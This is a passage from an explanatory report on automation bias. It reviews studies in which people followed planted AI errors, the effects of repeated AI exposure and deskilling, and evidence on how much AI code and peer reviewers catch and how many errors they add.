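*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

People can make these errors without believing that a machine is infallible. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to limited attention, which people direct elsewhere when a machine seems to have a task covered. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Schwartz's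 wrong formula, which took him hours to diagnose, was the kind of output people tend to defer to.

Automation bias is hard to measure when the AI is usually right, because there are few errors to miss. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial, the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 0.2% of all observations but equal to a tenth of the number with a wrong prediction. Researchers who want more cases plant errors among correct AI outputs and count how often people follow the planted errors.

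*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

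Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The effect may differ in size in a real clinic, which would soon stop using a product that was wrong three times in ten. Rarer errors could mislead readers less, because the system would be better overall, or more, because readers would have less reason to doubt it.

Wrong advice can also mislead people when they think it came from another person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. An AI assistant may still do more harm than a mistaken colleague because it gives much more advice.

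### Errors planted in writing plans

In most planted-error experiments, participants make one diagnosis at a time. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to delegated work by planting errors in *plans*, the lists of steps that an AI tool proposes before it carries out a request. Their 214 participants each did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance.

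Three of the five plans contained an error. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. Participants rated how ready the work was, rated it again later, and wrote feedback for the AI. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as over-reliance.

Between the two ratings, most participants had to answer a question designed to make them think, a technique psychologists call a *cognitive forcing function*. One group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

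The assumptions group over-relied on the AI least and the what-if group most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The raw results therefore show that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, which is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance.

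The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results but the least accurate in an appendix analysis that adjusts for the tasks and participants' traits. The adjusted accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This contradiction makes the result harder to interpret, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent.

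One possible explanation is that the adjusted figures are error rates. That would also explain why participants were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors in the raw data but appear more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis. If the figures are error rates, the real accuracies would be 67%, 48% and 42%, and the assumptions question would look useful. Until somebody checks the coding, the study is weak evidence either way.

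Interviews with 12 other people show more clearly how reviewers decide where to look. Seven opened the source material only after the AI had shown them its plan and draft, and five focused on the draft rather than the plan. Both kinds of question often sent people back to source material they had skipped. Having to think about a step seems to change what people look at, but its effect on the errors they catch is uncertain.

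### Physicians with faulty advice

The trial protocol *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study designed to measure automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so they should have been well prepared for it. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation on each. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

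*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received correct advice with physicians who received some faulty advice. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with correct advice and 73.3% in the group with some faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

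These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was correct. If the faulty advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

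Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated diagnosis study, with 223 healthcare professionals, included a baseline without AI advice. It reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below that baseline.

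### When AI help improves accuracy

AI advice can still help on average, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

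The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no randomly assigned control group, so a second look at the question could explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

The citations strongly influenced these changes. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

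| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought that a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had looked at the evidence but misjudged it, either because they misread it or because the source really did seem to support the wrong answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the ratings were the physicians' own, so someone already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously. Even so, asking an AI for citations clearly doesn't fully protect against its mistakes.

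Whether AI help improves accuracy depends on how often each is right when the physician and the AI disagree. Across the whole table, physicians adopted 64% of the AI's right answers and gave up 35% of their own right answers. At those rates, AI help would start to lower accuracy if the physician were right about 1.8 times as often as the AI in such disagreements (0.64/0.35). In this study, the AI was right in 171 of the 219 cases. An expert who reviews AI work in a narrow specialty may be right more often than the AI when they disagree.

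In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. More than half of the changes were therefore for the worse, although the study's automation bias rate was only 7% (38 of 560).

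The format of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats had no statistically significant effect.

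Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their own figures only weakly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25 to 31% with a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step version was also right more often, in 80% of cases versus 75%. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

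The clearer result is that when the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80% of cases. This is surprising, since doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. The radiologists may have taken a list of five possibilities as a sign that somebody had already considered the alternatives, but the study didn't test this explanation.

Physicians can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Being more suspicious of everything the model produced would not have helped the physicians here.

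All of these participants had their own answer, or at least a small, well-defined question, whereas a person who receives a 30-page draft usually has no version of their own to compare it with. Chanda's physicians also had to commit to an answer and inspect the sources before their final decision, which is more care than many people take with a draft. People could therefore over-rely on AI more often in long projects than in these trials.

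### What repetition does

A reviewer in a long project sees the same model's choices hundreds of times. Each choice may influence the reviewer only slightly, but together they can shift the reviewer's own standards. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups, exaggerating the small bias in its training data.

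The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched toward "sad", its bias was exactly 3%, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing else in the data predicts the answer, the best strategy is to always give the slightly more common one.

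A new group of participants first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. On each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. When the program disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the program's, also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

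Participants' bias did not increase when they saw other people's answers instead. When they saw the program's answers but believed a person had given them, their bias grew, but less than when they knew the answers came from a program. The effect therefore came partly from the program's stronger and more consistent bias and partly from how people regard AI. Repeated exposure can also help, since working with an accurate program improved people's judgments.

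Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but in this experiment the loop ran only once. People influenced a program, which influenced other people, but nobody trained a second program on the newly biased answers. The growth from 50.7% to 61.4% happened within one session with a fixed program, so it doesn't show that biases would keep growing over further rounds.

The result exposes a weakness in the common advice to form your own opinion before looking at the AI's. The participants did that on every trial, and their independent opinions still drifted. Similarly, vague sentences might gradually stop looking vague to someone who edits AI prose every day. Nobody has tested that, and judging faces for half a second is very different from editing.

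*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) examined what happens after people stop receiving an AI's advice. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, in which the two colours were split 40 to 60. These ten were harder than most, but people could still see the right answer.

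In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI advice got an average of 2.2 of the ten samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The students with AI advice still resisted most of the wrong advice. In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while 99 others worked alone throughout. The people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic error on the last 25 samples.

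Participants still knew how to do the task but had learned a wrong rule for one type of sample, probably because the AI's advice on the other samples had given them no reason to doubt it. People who work with a faulty assistant on a project might therefore keep making some of its errors after it is removed. But the participants were beginners who had learned the task minutes earlier, and the last phase directly followed the first. Experts with firm habits might be harder to mislead, and the effect might fade within a day.

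### Skill loss and shared checking

Reviewers can also get worse because they practise less. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

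The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. Critics pointed out that the centres carried out many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the highlights, a change in attention that could reverse more quickly.

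A reviewer may pay less attention because a machine has already checked the work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* with 42 people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half saw marks from a robot that they believed had inspected the boards first. Toward the end of the task, those working alone found an average of 4.2 defects, and those working with the robot found 3.3.

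The two groups spent about the same time searching and covered about the same area of the boards, so the people with a robot partner seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. A manager who measures review by time spent or pages opened would have missed the difference. The same could happen in software companies where AI tools comment on most changes before a person reads them, although one session with unfamiliar circuit boards can't show how large the effect would be.

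Almost all the experiments in this section used a single session or a small set of prepared cases. They can show that people follow planted errors under those conditions, but not what happens over months. With more practice, people might learn where a particular model tends to fail, or they might stop checking because it has been right for weeks. Only the colonoscopy study covers months of normal work, and it has the weakest control for other causes.

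One trial in real clinics found less AI influence on physicians than the laboratory results might suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA prepared consultations for some physicians before they saw their patients. A program did little better than chance at telling these physicians' clinical notes from those of other physicians, so there was no sign that they were copying the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors in this trial, and physicians can follow a few wrong suggestions without changing their notes in general.

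### Remedies and their costs

Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forced reflection, one of the older remedies, reduced over-reliance, but Ghosh and colleagues note that people found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome. How much people like a remedy is a poor guide to whether it works. In Ghosh and colleagues' own study, participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, yet the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance compared with no question.

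Explanations give reviewers more to read. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that they can also increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This may be a useful rule for long projects. A calculation with its intermediate results, or a claim with the exact passage that supports it, is quicker to check than to redo, but the same isn't true of an eloquent justification of a design choice.

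Another approach is to show people how uncertain an answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI use diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

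A coloured light takes hardly any time to read and draws attention to the cases that need it. The trial can't separate the light's effect from the general accuracy figure's, because the same physicians saw both. The light also depends on three other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake as the original model, a green light could make the person less likely to catch it.

Warning people that the AI could be wrong takes even less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up to Vicente and Matute's work with the same kind of tissue samples, such a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. However, Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation, and planted errors still lowered their scores. A general warning may wear off, or it may not help people tell which answers to doubt.

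Planted errors could also be a remedy. Airport security systems already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Similarly, someone could plant ten errors in a document or codebase before a review and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds six, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with only ten errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Someone also has to write believable errors, keep a list of them, and remove every one afterwards. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, the estimate will be too high.

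None of the trials above tested this method as a way of improving the review of AI work, and few measured how much time their remedies took. The evidence on time is about AI assistance itself. In the 2024 trial, physicians with a language model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later trial of patient-care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). More careful review would add to that time, so a team that counts on AI to save time may have to spend some of the savings on finding errors.

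## What AI reviewers catch and what they get wrong

People who can't check everything themselves can have an AI system do some of the checking, as the company that told its engineers to double their pull requests did. The model comments on the material it receives and often proposes fixes. The author accepts or ignores each one, and the accepted fixes change the artifact. The review removes an error only if every stage succeeds, and it can add one if the model objects to something correct and the author changes it.

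### Rare errors and false alarms

A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors. When errors are rare, even a reviewer that catches most of them can easily have low precision.

If 20 of a report's 1,000 passages contain an error, an AI reviewer that finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct passages will make 16 correct flags (0.8 × 20) and 49 wrong ones (0.05 × 980). Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16/65, or about 25%. Precision is low even with a 5% false-alarm rate because that rate applies to 980 passages, while the detection rate applies to only 20.

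Suppose the author accepts every flag, and half of the wrong ones introduce errors while the rest lead to harmless rewording. The review then adds about 25 errors to the report and removes 16, making it worse. If the author rejects 80% of the wrong flags and still accepts all the right ones, the review adds only about 5 errors and still removes 16.

The table shows the same reviewer at work on reports with more and fewer errors.

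| Errors in 1,000 passages | Errors removed | Wrong flags | Precision | Errors added, author accepts everything | Errors added, author rejects 80% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 23 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 25 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% | 25 | 5.0 |

Review adds about the same number of errors to all three reports, because most passages in each are correct. It removes fewer errors when there are fewer to find. In the cleanest report, even the careful author ends up with one more error than before.

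More generally, let P be the precision, A the share of right flags that the author accepts, B the share of wrong flags that the author accepts, and h the share of accepted wrong flags that do damage. If each accepted right flag removes one error, the review removes more errors than it adds when

P × A > (1 − P) × B × h.

When h is one half, an author who accepts every flag needs a reviewer with a precision above 33%. An author who accepts all the right flags and rejects 80% of the wrong ones needs one with a precision above only 9%.

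Authors may reject fewer than 80% of wrong flags. The dermatology study in the previous section found that physicians adopted 64% of the AI's right answers and gave up 35% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. An author with those rates would remove about 10 of the 20 errors and add 8 or 9. The rates may not carry over from medical questions to comments on a draft, but they show how much the result depends on the author.

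False alarms also take time. If the author needs five minutes to judge a flag, the 49 wrong ones take about four hours.

### What the model sees and what it writes

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools that developers can add to GitHub projects. The most popular, ChatGPT-CodeReview, runs when somebody opens or updates a pull request. It compares the old and new versions of the code, sends the changes to a model file by file, and posts a comment on each file. Developers can set it to skip some files and split up large changes.

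Five of the 16 tools gave the model only the changed code, without the title or description of the pull request. A model that sees only the changes can't tell that a function elsewhere depends on the old behaviour. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists wrong feedback caused by missing context as a problem with AI review, along with missed issues and too many comments.

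Unlike human reviewers, AI code reviewers seldom ask for context they lack. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their first comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Over 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. On human-written code, 88% of AI comments named a weakness and suggested a correction without asking anything, compared with 31% of human comments.

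This probably limits the kinds of error that AI review can find. Nguyen's software contained valid code based on a wrong assumption about galaxies. Asking why the damping was the same in every direction might have exposed that assumption, but improving any single line would not have.

The tools also differ in what they look for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which AI reviews of pull requests by coding agents focused more on style than on deeper concerns. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, 20% of Claude Code's comments and 99% of Cursor's were about defects, and Cursor usually left the fix to the developer. Averages across AI review tools can therefore be a poor guide to a particular product.

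### How often authors act on the comments

Sun and colleagues compared 4,486 AI comments with 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects, all on pull requests that the projects later merged. Language models judged whether each comment made a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the file followed it. In a test on comments that people had also labelled, the models were right about 90% of the time on whether the author had acted on the comment.

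| Reviewer | Comments | No specific suggestion | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 20% | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 23% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6% | 6.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 20% | 60.0% |

Vague comments explain only a little of the difference. Among comments that made a specific suggestion, authors acted on about 25% of those from the best tool and 75% of those from people. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained code, referred to a particular block of lines, or came from a review that a developer had requested. Sun and colleagues chose the tools in January 2025, and some used models as old as GPT-4, so current tools may do better.

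Zhong and colleagues found a similar difference in more recent data. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and the people made 25,673, so developers adopted nearly the same number from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. They left more than 73,000 of the AI suggestions unadopted.

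Developers adopted about 5,500 AI suggestions that concerned a defect, and only about 330 human ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because they count only suggestions that included replacement code, and people often describe a defect without writing the fix. They still show that a reviewer with a low adoption rate can make many useful comments.

An AI suggestion that developers don't adopt may still point to a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In 24.0%, the developer applied a different fix, so the comment may still have helped. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change.

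The 28.7% figure is not a false-alarm rate for AI review, because the sample excluded adopted suggestions and those that nobody answered. About 86% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started got no reply.

Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion fixed an error, either, because many suggestions concern clarity or style, and developers can adopt wrong ones. Zhong and colleagues measured the code before and after each adopted suggestion and found that AI suggestions made it slightly more complex on average, while human suggestions made it slightly simpler. The differences were tiny. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code and human ones 0.09. None of these measurements was a count of faults.

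Authority may also explain part of the difference in adoption. A human reviewer can refuse to approve a change until the author deals with a comment, but an author can usually ignore a bot without consequences.

### Vendors' figures and merge rates

Companies that sell AI review tools report better results. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 report by one of them, Qodo, which surveyed 609 developers. Among those who used AI review, 81% said quality had improved. Qodo also reported that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on.

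The first figure reflects users' opinions. The second shows how often people commented, and a lack of comments could mean that the AI had caught everything or that people had stopped looking closely. At the company that doubled its pull requests, human comments became less common as AI review spread, so Qodo's figure is unsurprising, but it isn't evidence of quality.

Human comments have also become rarer on code with no visible trace of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI-written code, but by June 2026 they wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. For pull requests with AI-written code, the figure was 36%. These figures don't establish whether AI reviewers caused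 the decline.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether AI can review code without people, using pull requests with AI-written code. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers conclude that AI tools should add to human review and not replace it.

That advice is sensible, but the merge rates don't prove it. A pull request that interests nobody will get only automatic comments and then lapse, however good those comments are. Merging is also an odd measure of a reviewer's success, since a review that stops a faulty change has worked.

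They also blame noisy comments for the abandoned pull requests. In 60% of the 98 that projects closed without merging, fewer than three in ten AI comments raised a serious issue, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. But they did not score the comments on merged pull requests, so those comments may have been just as noisy.

Comparing the bug fixes that follow code with and without AI review would be more informative than adoption rates. He et al. made a similar comparison between AI-written code and other pull requests. Researchers would have to choose at random which code the AI reviews, because teams may otherwise send it their riskiest changes.

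### Meta's trials of AI-written fixes

Meta has run randomized trials of AI in code review, but the trials measured time, not faults. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people review the code and an AI writes the fixes. For example, a reviewer might ask the programmer to check that a value exists before using it, and the model proposes a patch that adds the check. The system showed a patch if it passed the company's automatic checks or if the reviewer approved it.

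The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024 and used GPT-4o. Some engineers saw AI patches and others didn't. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when engineers saw the patches. Reviewers also spent 5.5% more time looking at those changes according to the paper's text, or 6.7% more according to its results table. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patches before approving a change.

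In the second trial, which ran until December, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still open them, but normally only authors saw them. The increases shrank to 0.4% in review time and 1.2% in viewing time, and neither was statistically significant.

Collapsing the patches solved the time problem, but its effect on errors is unknown. Reviewers may have wasted the extra minutes in the first trial, or they may have used them to catch some bad patches. Authors applied a patch for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second. This suggests that reviewers had not been blocking many patches, but they could have blocked a few harmful ones without noticeably changing these rates.

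Meta then trained its own model on 64,000 pairs of comments and patches, and the share of such comments for which authors applied a patch rose to 19.7% by March 2025. This was a general rollout without a control group. In an offline test on 206 comments, the new model produced exactly the same file as the engineer in 68% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. This measure is strict, since a correct fix fails if it differs from the engineer's by even a variable name. But it can't reveal the engineer's own mistakes, because any exact match counts as a success.

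The extra work in the first trial is a general risk of AI review, because someone has to check every proposed fix. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort but could also increase the number of comments without shortening the wait for a review. In one adaptation in *Level Up!*, authors run the AI review before they submit their code to a person. The author then sorts out the false alarms instead of the human reviewer, but may also be less willing to believe a correct criticism.

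### AI feedback on peer reviews

Researchers have no test suite for most of what a paper claims, so they depend heavily on peer review. The largest randomized trial of AI in peer review took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In this trial, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an AI comment on the reviews, not the papers (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

The system checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate or petty, and a fifth formatted the rest. Automatic tests then blocked the feedback on 829 reviews. The system judged that another 2,692 reviews needed no feedback.

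Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the feedback, and reviewers were free to ignore it. Of those who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback. Even if none of the selected reviewers who received no feedback made revisions, 22% of the whole selected group would have revised their reviews, more than twice the control group's share.

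Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The revisions added an average of 80 words. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* reports that the trial also made authors' responses 48 words longer on average.

The trial is good evidence that busy people will act on AI comments that have passed a strict filter, but it doesn't show that papers ended up with fewer errors. The system wasn't supposed to raise new criticisms, and longer reviews and responses may not lead to corrections.

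### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and had an AI review the papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on the pilot, which added one clearly marked AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It wrote all the reviews within a day, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper.

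The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it.

Authors and review committee members rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. But they also rated AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points). One would expect these ratings for a reviewer that makes many objections, some of them wrong.

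Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. It also doesn't measure how many of the technical errors were real, because an author may be impressed by a confident objection that nobody has checked, or dismiss a correct one.

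### Planted errors in papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known errors. A language model altered the source files of published AAAI-25 papers to introduce 783 errors, one per test. The full review system and a model given a single prompt each reviewed every altered paper. An AI judge then decided whether each review had explicitly identified the planted error.

| Where the error was planted | Errors | Single prompt | Full system |
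|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system found 50% more errors than the single prompt. The gain was largest for errors in the paper's story, of which the single prompt found about a third. Anyone checking a long report can easily do the same by going through it several times with a different question each time.

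The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. When a system condenses its findings into one review, it can drop correct ones. A user who has the intermediate notes can check for this.

These figures are all detection rates, so they don't measure how many false alarms an author would have to read. A review gets the same credit for finding the planted error whether it makes three objections or forty. If the reviewer in the worked example had a detection rate of 64%, it would find about 13 of the 20 errors. If the author accepted every flag, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than 2.6% of the correct passages to do more good than harm. If the author rejected 80% of the wrong flags, the limit would be 13%.

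Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A submitted paper's real errors are those its authors missed, whereas nobody had tried to remove the planted ones. A model also invented the planted errors, and models may be better at recognising mistakes that a model would invent. *FLAWS*, a 2025 benchmark on which Biswas and colleagues based their method, covers only technical errors. The AI found technical errors most easily in Biswas and colleagues' own test, so results for these errors alone may overstate how well AI does in a complete review.

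### Does AI review remove more errors than it adds?

AI review of code probably removes more errors than it adds, provided that developers decide which suggestions to accept. None of the field studies above counted both, but Zhong and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate.

Developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions, of which about 5,500 concerned a defect. If only half of those 5,500 removed a real error, AI review removed about 2,750 errors. To introduce as many errors as were removed, about 23% of the other 11,850 adopted suggestions would have had to introduce one.

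That seems high for changes that added a quarter of a line of code on average and that a developer had accepted. For comparison, the coding agent Qwen Code caused new failures in about 10% of its repairs, and those were attempts to fix real bugs. But the estimate depends heavily on how many of the 5,500 suggestions are assumed to have removed a real error. If only a fifth did, the others would cancel the benefit by doing harm just 8% of the time, and the answer would be much less certain.

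Tests help by rejecting some bad fixes before anyone accepts them, as in Meta's system, but a patch can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. An AI reviewer may also share the mistakes of an AI author from the same company. In 94% of the few conversations where an AI reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

For prose and research, AI review probably helps when the draft is early and has many errors, and the author knows the subject. It can easily harm a polished document if the author accepts whatever sounds plausible. The studies of human reviewers suggest this danger is real, since people often gave up correct answers in favour of a machine's wrong ones. The same reviewer's precision falls as an artifact improves, so a review that was worthwhile early in a project may do damage near the end.

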